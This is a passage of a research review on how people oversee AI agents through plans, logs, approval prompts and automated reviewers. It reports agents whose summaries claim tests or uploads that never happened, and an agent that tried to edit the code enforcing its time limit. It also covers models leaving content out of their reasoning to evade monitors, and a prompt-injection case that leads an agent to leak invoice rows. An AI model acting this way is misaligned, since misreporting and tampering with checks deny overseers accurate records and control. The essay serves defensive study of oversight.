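An agent must recognise that information is missing before it can ask for it, and *LHAW* concluded in February 2026 that agents had no robust way to recognise this. Making them ask more often is a poor remedy, because an agent that questions every request will catch all the vague ones but also bother users whose requests were clear. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to decide when to ask, therefore measures both how often an agent queries vague instructions and how often it correctly judges whether a question is needed. Methods with similar scores on the first measure differed substantially on the second. *Asking What Matters* (2026) points out that the user must also be able to answer. Someone who reports a software bug can usually describe what they saw, but usually can't say which function caused it.

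The questions an agent asks before starting may be more useful than the editable plan. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) built a planning mode for Microsoft Excel and had 24 people compare it with an agent that started work immediately (*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*). Participants answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions. Only ten participants changed the first plan, and only two edited it directly, although fourteen spoke well of being able to. Of the new requirements people expressed while using the planning mode, 37% came in answers to questions and 7% after they had seen a plan.

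Participants also made fewer corrections afterwards and mostly preferred the planning mode. But it took longer (10.4 minutes versus 8.8) and produced similar spreadsheets. Participants had received a fuller tutorial for the planning mode, which may have influenced their preference.

The Excel prototype sensibly limits interruptions by never repeating a question. If the user skips an important one, the agent makes an assumption and includes it in the plan.

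Questions are least disruptive before work starts, but the agent may not find the resident prices until it opens the ticket page. It should therefore be able to look things up, without changing anything, before it proposes a plan. Magentic-UI can search the web at this stage. Once work is under way, it is designed to interrupt the user only after its other agents have failed. That rule would rarely help the family, because an agent that finds a standard ticket price has not failed. Five of the twelve participants wanted more questions when a task was vague, and two wanted them grouped into one interruption.

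### How much detail to show

Feng and colleagues write that too little detail in a plan undermines oversight and too much overwhelms the user. Kumar and colleagues limited plans to seven steps of one sentence each and left out technical detail. People are more likely to read such a plan, but the step "find the price of day tickets" would meet these limits and still leave out the question of residency. Feng, Pu and colleagues suggest varying the length by task, with full plans for predictable work such as literature reviews and short, partial ones for brainstorming.

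Users often don't read long plans in full. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners for *WAYPOINT*, and six skimmed plans, limited their time on them or approved them with little review. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could reverse the work or expected to check the result. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. That can be reasonable for code, but it would be a bad choice for a flight booking. Another said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

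Felder and colleagues' own system, Waypoint, keeps the detail but hides most of it by default. Scope, important decisions and assumptions stay visible, and the user can click to see instructions meant only for the agent. The agent must label each assumption as based on the project's code, a named outside source, a test it will run later, or nothing. If the code doesn't support an assumption, the agent must either plan a test or state what would happen if the assumption were false. In the aquarium case, the plan would include a line such as "Assumes you live outside Washington; if not, the passes may not save money". This seems much better than a longer plan because it directs the user's attention to the one fact that they know and the agent doesn't.

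The team then had sixteen developers plan one software feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary planning mode of Claude Code or Codex, using 2026 models. With Waypoint, more of the developers' changes concerned what the software should do and how to check it. They also reported feeling more in control and more ready to accept the work the agent planned, but they took longer to review it. Given He and colleagues' results, readiness to accept a plan is weak evidence that the plan is right.

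### Showing later changes against the agreed plan

A plan may change because the user asks for a revision or because the agent meets an obstacle. A product can show the whole new plan or mark how it differs from the one the user accepted. Three participants in the Magentic-UI study wanted changes to be more visible. Marking the differences saves the user from rereading the whole plan and shows whether the agent ignored a comment or changed something the user didn't ask it to. Waypoint highlights added and removed text and keeps each reviewed version with the user's comments.

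Marking only the edited text can also mislead users, because a step's effect may change even if its wording doesn't. If the family asks for weekend prices in step 2, "multiply by four" looks the same in step 3 but now gives a different total. The agent should therefore also mark the steps that depend on an edit. It would be better to ask for approval again only if the revision goes beyond what the user requested, since three Magentic-UI participants found it excessive to request a change and then have to approve the plan containing it.

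Keeping the old version of a plan also helps users who want to go back to steps the system has replaced, as some Cocoa users did because the earlier results were still useful. Software teams sometimes store plans alongside their code, although *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) treats it as an open question whether this improves the work. A stored plan at least lets the user check what the agent did against what they accepted, which is useful because agents do not always follow the plan.

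## Recording what the agent did so that people can find errors

Users need a record of what an agent did so that they can compare its work with the plan they accepted. Many products provide a trace, which puts the plan, the model's stated reasoning, its actions and a closing summary into one scrolling column. These four parts look alike on the screen but differ a great deal as evidence of what the agent did. Even an accurate trace may not help much, because people often miss errors that are in plain view.

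### What the software records and what the model writes

When an agent opens a web page or runs a command, the software around the model carries out the request and can record it, along with the result, in an action log. The model generates the stated reasoning and the final summary as it does any other text, by producing words that fit what came before. This process doesn't guarantee that they match the log, so an agent can write "All tests pass" without having run a test.

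Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final messages with the logs of real sessions in which developers used coding agents, mostly Claude Code. One agent wrote as though it had run the tests, but it had only searched the text of the test files. Another reported that it had uploaded its changes to the shared copy of a project, although the log contained no upload command. These agents may not have been trying to deceive anyone, but they described an end state as though they had checked it.

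It isn't clear how common this is. The researchers checked 99 claims against the logs and found a supporting action for only 36, but they didn't choose the claims to be representative of all reports. Some of the other 63 couldn't be checked, such as a count of modified files. The researchers also had a language model judge the same claims, and it accepted 66. A product that uses a second model to check the first one's claims could also accept too many.

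The median session had 59 actions and the median summary made four claims. On average, a summary referred to about 9% of the actions, which isn't a fault in itself because summaries should be short. Agents also skipped an average of 28% of their planned steps, and the further they strayed from the plan, the more the sequence in the summary resembled the plan instead of the log. This is more worrying, because a user who checks the summary against the plan may find that they agree even though the agent did something else. The analysis sorted actions into only six broad types, so it can show a tendency across sessions but not whether a particular summary is wrong.

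The log is better evidence, but someone still has to interpret it. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which checks of an online service passed because they reused a stored response and never contacted the service. The stored response was in the records, but a user who saw only a row of passed checks would have missed it.

The software must also keep the log where the agent can't edit it. Passi and Singh describe a test by the company Sakana AI in which a research agent's experiments exceeded a time limit. The agent tried to change the code that set the limit, when it should have made the experiments faster. Such an agent could presumably also alter a log stored in the same folder as that code.

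### How far to rely on stated reasoning

Stated reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the text a model writes while it works on a problem. It can be more useful than a summary because it may appear early enough for people to object before the model acts. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that overseers can read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They also warned that this method misses some misbehaviour and may stop working as models change.

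An agent's written reasoning can be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect what led to the action. It can also be uninformative, because the model did the important part of the work without writing it down. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite earlier experiments that found unfaithful reasoning in language models. One developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) estimated that an agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time and still sounded very confident.

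Recent research has focused on whether models' reasoning will stay informative, and the outlook has worsened within a year. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented models' lack of control over what they wrote in their reasoning as reassuring. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

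The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar trend when it tested models before their release. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026), published in December, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The full paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

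According to a Chinese news report on these tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't establish how often models do this in ordinary use.

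This evidence suggests treating the reasoning that a booking agent displays as a lead, not as proof, though it doesn't give an error rate for that reasoning. If the agent comparing aquarium passes writes that it will assume the family lives outside Washington, the user can correct it. But the agent may also make that assumption without writing it down. An explanation that the agent gives afterwards, when the user asks why it did something, is even weaker evidence. Passi and Singh call such explanations a poor substitute for a reliable record because they can be wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

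Users may also see less reasoning than researchers do, as with the summaries in Claude Code. Only 11.5% of Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, which also include some from Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI, contained any separate reasoning text. Its median length was 40 characters, about one short sentence. They take this as a sign that the products summarised the reasoning, although that doesn't explain why most sessions had none. Magentic-UI can shorten actions too, by collapsing a group of them into a summary. This seems better because the user can expand the summary to see the original actions.

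### A right answer from a wrong method

Some errors are not visible in the result. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology lab that was testing agents on routine analyses. In one task, the agent had to use video of fruit flies to calculate each fly's average speed with a light on and with it off, then average across the flies. It produced a tidy file with values within the lab's tolerance, and the scientists initially thought it had succeeded.

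When they reviewed the agent's steps, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group. The lead researcher called its result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". To illustrate with invented numbers, three flies might move at 6, 11 and 16 mm per second with the light on, and at 5, 9 and 13 with it off. The averages are 11 and 9, a difference of 2. An agent that used only the middle fly would get the same difference, but it would get 1 from the first fly and 3 from the third.

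A scientist who needs to know how much the flies vary, or anyone who will run the same analysis again next week, has to inspect the agent's method, so the record has to include the code it ran. These users can't rely on an answer that just happens to be right, though that may be enough for someone who wants a single number once.

Reading an agent's full log isn't a realistic way to find errors. Passi and Singh describe a study in which Magentic-One, a team of five agents, was asked which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the raw log came to 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a user would need half an hour to read it. The user could probably answer the question faster with a list of birthplaces and a map.

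### What developers check instead

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers rarely watched an agent while it ran, and most never deliberately looked at its reasoning. The researchers suggest this was because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. People who now give agents a day's work at a time have more reason to look, but they also have far more to read.

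To review finished work, the developers relied on four shortcuts:

- They treated a good plan as a sign that the agent had worked well.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's reasons or its summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One had shipped a feature in a programming language that they had not known a month earlier.

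Dhanorkar and colleagues see these as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which seems fair for a prototype that nobody will depend on. But a plan is poor evidence of what an agent did if agents skip more than a quarter of their planned steps. Users who defer to the agent on unfamiliar subjects also check least where they are least likely to notice a mistake by chance.

### Three attempts to improve the trace

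Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested how well people find errors with Magentic-UI's trace, then tried to redesign it. Each of their three studies had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

The first was the study with the aquarium question. Participants ran two other tasks at the same time, and person and agent together got one of nine pizza orders and five of ten recipe searches wrong. In the failed pizza order, the text listed three items added to the cart. The participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. Most people found the trace repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

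For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation display was a short written answer with phrases linked to screenshots. The specification had a checklist of requirements the answer had to meet, then a list of assumptions the agent had made. Participants judged whether the agent's answers to finished tasks were correct. When an answer was wrong, they judged it to be wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification.

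Each display came with different questions, so some of this gap may reflect how hard the questions were. Participants also took longer with the specification, at nearly nine minutes per answer compared with about six and a half for the other displays. Their written comments are more informative than the scores. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart encourages that judgement because it shows the steps without the details. But people were also confused when a display left the process out, and they went back to the full trace most often when using the specification.

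The design in the final study therefore showed requirements and assumptions beside the full trace and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this design and four with the standard trace. Half the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published.

| Measure | Standard trace | New design |
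|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after missing a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

People caught no more errors with the new design than with the standard trace. Accuracy rose slightly, only because people accepted two correct answers that had been wrongly rejected with the standard trace. Catching an error took about 40 seconds less, but with so few cases even that could be chance.

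The change in confidence matters most. With the standard trace, people were less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, so their doubt gave them a reason to look again. With the new design, they were about equally sure of both. The researchers suspect that the green ticks caused this. The design showed a tick beside each requirement that the agent described as complete, even when the agent was wrong.

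The study was small, and participants could use the web to redo the task themselves. That may have hidden some benefit of the new design, because people would be less likely to redo the task in everyday use. Still, the results are a reason not to judge a trace by how much users like it or how sure they feel.

### Passing tests and missed faults

Unlike most users, programmers can check an agent's work by running it and seeing whether it fails. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps. They gave 36 people six short Python tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code. The code was correct in two tasks, had a seeded error that made the supplied checks fail in two, and had a silent defect, a seeded error that the checks did not catch, in the other two. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only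 basic functionality.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%). They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they missed (79%). Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, while beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to the share fixed.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the supplied checks, but in 23 of these the extra step was generic, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to "check" the code. They tested something specific to the task in 40 cases, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the fault. In five cases the participant had that evidence on the screen and did not recognise it.

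In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose this error. Testing a $40 charge followed by a $40 refund would, because the code would return $40 instead of zero. The hard part is thinking of that test, and a line such as "Not tested: refunds" would suggest it, while a log of everything the agent did would not.

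People spent 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they recognised and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. This doesn't prove that slowing down helps, since someone who finds a defect also has to spend time fixing it.

A visible failure may make people more careful for a short while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a task that had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. The 9% comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Across the whole study, it made no difference whether the silent defect came before or after the visible failure. If the effect is real, users of agents that usually succeed would lose their caution long before the next error.

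### Having a model point to the decisions worth checking

Since people miss the important line in a long record, another model could look for it. Sun and colleagues built AgentMonBench to test whether models can do this for software projects. One part contains programs that no longer behave as documented but still pass their existing tests. Another uses 100 real sessions in which a developer later objected to something the agent had done. The model receives only the record from before the objection and must identify the decision the developer should have checked and give the evidence for it.

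Given the plain record of these sessions, eight models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of cases. For the three models whose results the researchers broke down by record length, the average fell from 67% on the shortest third of the records to 42% on the longest third, where a person would most want help. The models tested included GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, which newer models have since overtaken, so current scores may be higher.

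The way the software arranges the record also matters. Sun and colleagues' method groups each request with the actions and responses that followed it, and links every item to its source. Ordinary code does the grouping, so it adds no new model-written account. With this method, all eight models found the correct evidence in a larger share of sessions, between 37% and 61%, and the share rose by 11 percentage points on the longest records. However, some models found the evidence more often without describing the decision any better.

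The researchers also added this kind of review to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for five research tasks. In one, the training data included samples derived from the validation data, so an improved score was meaningless. In another, the new method beat the old one, but the two had different search budgets. Codex disclosed these problems only when the review was added. Five selected cases can't establish how often the review works, and nobody has tested whether users would act on what it flags. If nine out of ten flagged decisions are harmless, users may just skim the list.

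### What to show first

These studies support a display that opens with the requirements for the answer and the agent's assumptions, and keeps the full log one click away. People preferred this layout to the other redesigns and may find errors faster with it, but no study has shown that it helps them find more errors. The details of the design therefore matter, especially how the display marks something as done.

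For the aquarium question, the first screen might look like this, using the invented price of $350 for the passes:

| Item | Status | What the link opens |
|---|---|---|
| Price of annual passes | Found: $350 | The membership page as the agent saw it |
| Youth day-ticket price | Not found; the agent estimated it | The pages it searched |
| Date of the visits | Assumed: Saturdays | The ticket calendar |
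| Where the family lives | Assumed: outside Washington | The residency box, left unticked |

The second row is the most useful, because only half of the participants whose agent had estimated the youth price noticed that it had done so. An ordinary summary would give the total without showing that part of it was a guess. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final design separates requirements that the agent met, those it contradicted and those for which it found no information. One participant in the second study ranked the specification first because only the specification showed what the agent couldn't find.

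The word "Found" should depend on the log, not on the agent's own account. A claim about an action, such as "sent the email", can link to the tool call that performed it. A claim about an outcome, such as "the bug is fixed", needs a link to whatever verified it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose marking outcome claims that have no such check in the log, which would have caught the agent that never ran its tests. The interface should also describe what each check covered. If it shows "Passed 12 tests; none includes a refund", the user can see that refunds still need checking, whereas a green tick may lead them to stop checking.

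The same researchers suggest showing the plan beside the log, so that users can see which planned steps have no matching action and which actions were never in the plan. This would take little reading and would correct for summaries that tend to describe what was planned rather than what was done. It would not have exposed the fruit-fly error unless the plan included averaging each fly separately, which is another reason why plans should state the method as well as the outcome.

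A plot sometimes helps people find errors better than any list. For another task in the fruit-fly lab, the lead researcher plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs over time. A walking fly alternates these legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, there is an error earlier in the analysis. He could check this in a moment without reading any code. But the plot would still look plausible if the agent had shifted every label by one video frame, an error that occurs when data passes between a programming language that counts from zero and one that counts from one. Catching that error requires a separate check that the labels match the video frames.

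## Asking people to approve actions

An approval prompt gives people a chance to prevent an agent's error, while a log helps them find it afterward. But people who see many prompts tend to click "allow" without reading, and so miss the chance to prevent errors. Designers therefore have to decide which actions should require approval before they decide what the prompt should show.

A product can ask the user about every action or decide on some without asking. With standing rules, the user specifies in advance which kinds of action are always allowed, always refused or always asked about. With automated review, a model decides in the user's place whether an action may run. Claude Code and Codex combine user prompts, standing rules and automated review with a sandbox. OpenAI separates Codex's sandbox mode, which limits what the agent can technically do, from its approval policy, which determines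 when the agent must ask. Routine work inside the sandbox runs without a prompt, so a user whose sandbox is too restrictive for ordinary work will see many prompts.

When Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026, the products tended to either prompt users frequently or rely on automated review that users could barely see into or adjust. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that a permission covered and offered no way to agree in advance. They found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode.

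### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many prompts in a row. Much of the usage data comes from Claude Code. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

These figures don't prove that users are careless, because if 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a user who reads every word should approve 97. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which is better evidence of how carefully they review, although a rejected plan may only need a small change.

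An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, but the drop is consistent with approval fatigue.

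The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where they had nothing to lose from a destructive command, and people are probably more careful with their own files. Anthropic also ran the experiment to support a change to its product. But even if people caught dangerous commands three times as often in real projects, they would still approve most of them.

Prompts also lead people to turn them off. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any code in a language such as Python. A Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere, so such a rule is nearly as permissive as having no prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*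 (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI found similarly broad Python rules among its own staff. A product that asks too often can therefore leave its users less protected than one that asks rarely.

People are partly aware that they don't always review requests carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 reached the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default (respondents could choose several answers). A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate because people were judging themselves. One interviewee complained that careful review defeats the purpose of a fast agent if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

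People look at some requests more closely than others, however. About 77% of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at requests they didn't expect. A product that asked mainly about these would be asking when people still pay attention.

### When users write their own rules

Standing rules seem like a good way to reduce prompts without giving up control. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. Of the day's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

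One group approved or denied every action. A second group had automated review, in which a model let eight actions run and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the tasks. People in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

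| | Approve every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Actions beyond the request that were blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when prompted about such an action | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of this overreach than approving every action did, and 14.5 points less than automated review did. The difference from automated review is less certain because it was no longer significant under the strictest correction for multiple comparisons. The reviewing model never blocked anything itself, so the experiment can't show how well automated review works without a person involved.

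The rules had little effect because most of them still left the participant to decide when an action came up. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 participants chose it for all four of theirs. In this group, the agent ran 148 actions that went beyond the request. Participants approved 133 of them when asked, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

Choosing "ask" explains why the decisions came back to the user, but not why these users approved more than the others. Part of the gap in approval rates arises because people who had chosen "never" for private data didn't get prompts about it, and those who did were probably more permissive. This can't explain the lower share of actions blocked, since that figure includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. The experiment can't test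 that guess, but participants in all three groups reported feeling about equally in control.

The private-data rule is the clearest missed opportunity. Both requests for private data went beyond the tasks, so "never" would have blocked them without getting in the way of the work. Ten people chose "never" and 23 chose "ask". Choosing "ask" was sensible for someone who didn't know what requests were coming, and across the whole study, "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the tasks needed.

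Actions that go beyond a request can be welcome. Of the people who approved every action individually, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would consider helpful. The simulation also involved nobody's real money or messages. But participants in the standing-rules group approved 24 of 56 actions of a kind to which they had answered "never" minutes earlier, in a questionnaire before the simulated day.

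Yan recommends that the setup screen show users what "ask" will mean, with example prompts and an estimate of how many they would get. This seems worth doing because "ask" sounds like the cautious middle option, but it only postpones the decision to a moment when the user may be less careful.

### Rules with a narrower scope

Many of Yan's participants may have chosen "ask" because the alternatives were too broad. Few people want an assistant that is always allowed to spend money, or one that never is. The "always allow" option in current products is often too broad as well. A user who clicks it to let an agent search the sales folder for a price list may also be letting it search every folder on the computer from then on.

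*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a layer between the agent and its tools that offers narrower choices. If the agent tries to email a brochure, the user can allow that one email, or allow future emails within limits on the recipient and on the folder from which attachments come. ConLeash describes each request by what it reads, where the result goes, how sensitive the data is and what effect the action has. Requests that fall within an earlier permission run without a prompt. A request that exceeds the permission in any of these respects triggers a new prompt, which can offer a somewhat wider rule.

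In a study, 16 participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and in 13.3% with the usual "always allow" button. About 42% of the agent's tool calls then ran without a prompt, and 15 of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash. Before the study, 13 had said they used "always allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only three had said they read prompts carefully.

Fewer prompts and narrower permissions are both improvements, but these results show which options people chose and liked, not whether they chose the right scope. Someone who clicks without reading can still give an agent access to a folder and everything in it.

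Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real work sessions and counted 291 times an agent went beyond what the user had authorised. ConLeash flagged 278 of these, while Claude Code's automated review stopped six. In one session, the automated review let an agent working on one project delete a folder belonging to another. The comparison favours ConLeash because its designers defined the boundaries used to count crossings, and many crossings were probably harmless. The designers acknowledge that Claude Code's review checks for dangerous actions and was never meant to track the scope of earlier permissions.

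Software has to recognise which actions a rule covers, which is hard when the rule is written in ordinary words. Yan built a classifier that sorts tools by their consequences, then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rules should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Participants in Li and colleagues' study wrote 48 rules in their own words, and ConLeash enforced 45 correctly. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague. A product should show the user how it has interpreted a rule, preferably with an example of an action that the rule would block and a similar one that it would allow.

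Salerno and colleagues warn against letting the software write rules by learning from what the user approves, because a run of approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline rather than a preference. Yan proposes that the system suggest a narrow rule, such as always allowing messages to one frequent recipient, and ask the user to confirm it. The suggestion should probably come after the task is finished, since during the task it would be one more prompt to dismiss.

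### Automated review in Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic and OpenAI have responded to approval fatigue by having a model make most approval decisions. Anthropic's version, auto mode, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

As Anthropic described it in March, auto mode lets the agent read and search files freely, and edit files within the project folder. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the reviewer. A quick check flags actions that might be dangerous, and only for those does the model take longer to reason about what the user authorised. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user goes back to making the decisions.

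In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone dangerously beyond its instructions, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Adding the slower check to the quick one raised the miss rate on the real cases from 6.6% to 17%, but cut the share of ordinary actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for far fewer interruptions.

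In the later experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped six that auto mode had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943, so adding a tired human reviewer to auto mode would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, and those with riskier work may have preferred to approve actions themselves.

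Codex has a similar option called Auto-review, in which a separate agent judges requests to leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 would have interrupted the user. The reviewer approved 713 of the 720 and denied seven. After those denials, the agent found another way four times and stopped to ask the user three times. In tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped.

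The Codex reviewer approves about 99% of requests, slightly more than the 97% that Claude Code's users approve. An approval rate can't distinguish a good reviewer from a careless one, because the difference is in whether they refuse the right actions.

The two companies differ in what they let the reviewer see. Anthropic removes the agent's messages so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into approving something. It also removes the results of tool calls, which may contain planted instructions. Without those results, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that sees relevant tool results and the agent's visible updates, but not its hidden reasoning. This gives the reviewer more context but exposes it to more text that could mislead it.

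In July 2026, a company commissioned by Anthropic tested both products against prompt injection. None of 720 attacks succeeded against each of three Claude models in auto mode, but this is weak evidence about the reviewer, because only 0.09% succeeded on average with permission checks bypassed. The results are more informative for Codex, whose reviewer cut the success rate from 19% to 5.8%, a large reduction but far from complete protection.

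Wang and colleagues argue that automated review can't replace people. The same trick can fool both a model and the model guarding it, and a user's request often lacks the information needed for the decision. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent picked the running job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A reviewer, however capable, can't determine which job the user meant if nothing in the conversation identifies it.

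This objection is correct, but it applies to fewer decisions than Wang and colleagues suggest. Most prompts don't depend on anything that only the user knows, and for those the model did far better in the experiment with paid testers. A person could fix the errors that remain. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For instance, it took "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. The user could have quickly clarified whether they meant that. A reviewer should therefore refer a dangerous action to the user when consent is unclear, even if it has found something that looks like agreement.

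Both companies acknowledge that their reviewers have limits. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the Codex reviewer into approving commands, and that the reviewer is never shown what the agent does inside the sandbox.

### A forbidden result from permitted steps

Once a product has decided to ask, the prompt has to contain enough for the user to make the decision. A description of the next action often isn't enough, as an example from Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, shows. A user asks an agent to reconcile some supplier invoices and send the external auditor "summary totals only". The agent then does the following:

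1. It reads the invoices, which the task requires. Among them is a vendor's note with hidden instructions.
2. Following those instructions, it copies the individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It is allowed to create files.
3. It asks to send report.csv to the auditor, who is an approved recipient.

A prompt for the last step might read "Send report.csv to the auditor?" The tool, the recipient and the file name are all correct, so a careful user would probably approve. But the auditor would then get every invoice row, which the user had prohibited. To notice the problem, the user has to connect the original instruction, the contents of the file and the request to send it.

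Hossain and colleagues designed a prompt called the Cumulative Consent Ledger to make that connection. It quotes the user's original restriction word for word and shows the exact tool, file and recipient. A statement above the buttons describes the combined effect, explaining that the attachment was "built from raw invoice rows" and that sending it would pass them to the auditor. Links lead to the recorded events behind this statement. The prompt leaves the user to judge whether the action breaks the restriction.

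The information comes from software that tracks where each file's contents originated. When the agent creates a file, the software records the sources of everything that went into it. If report.csv draws on the invoice rows and a template, it inherits both origins, and so does any compressed copy. This method is deliberately cautious, so a file may inherit a sensitive origin without containing anything sensitive.

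### How much a better prompt helps

The researchers compared four prompts with 80 volunteers, 20 per prompt. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 | 23.4 seconds |
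| The original instruction and a full log as well | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 | 38.6 seconds |
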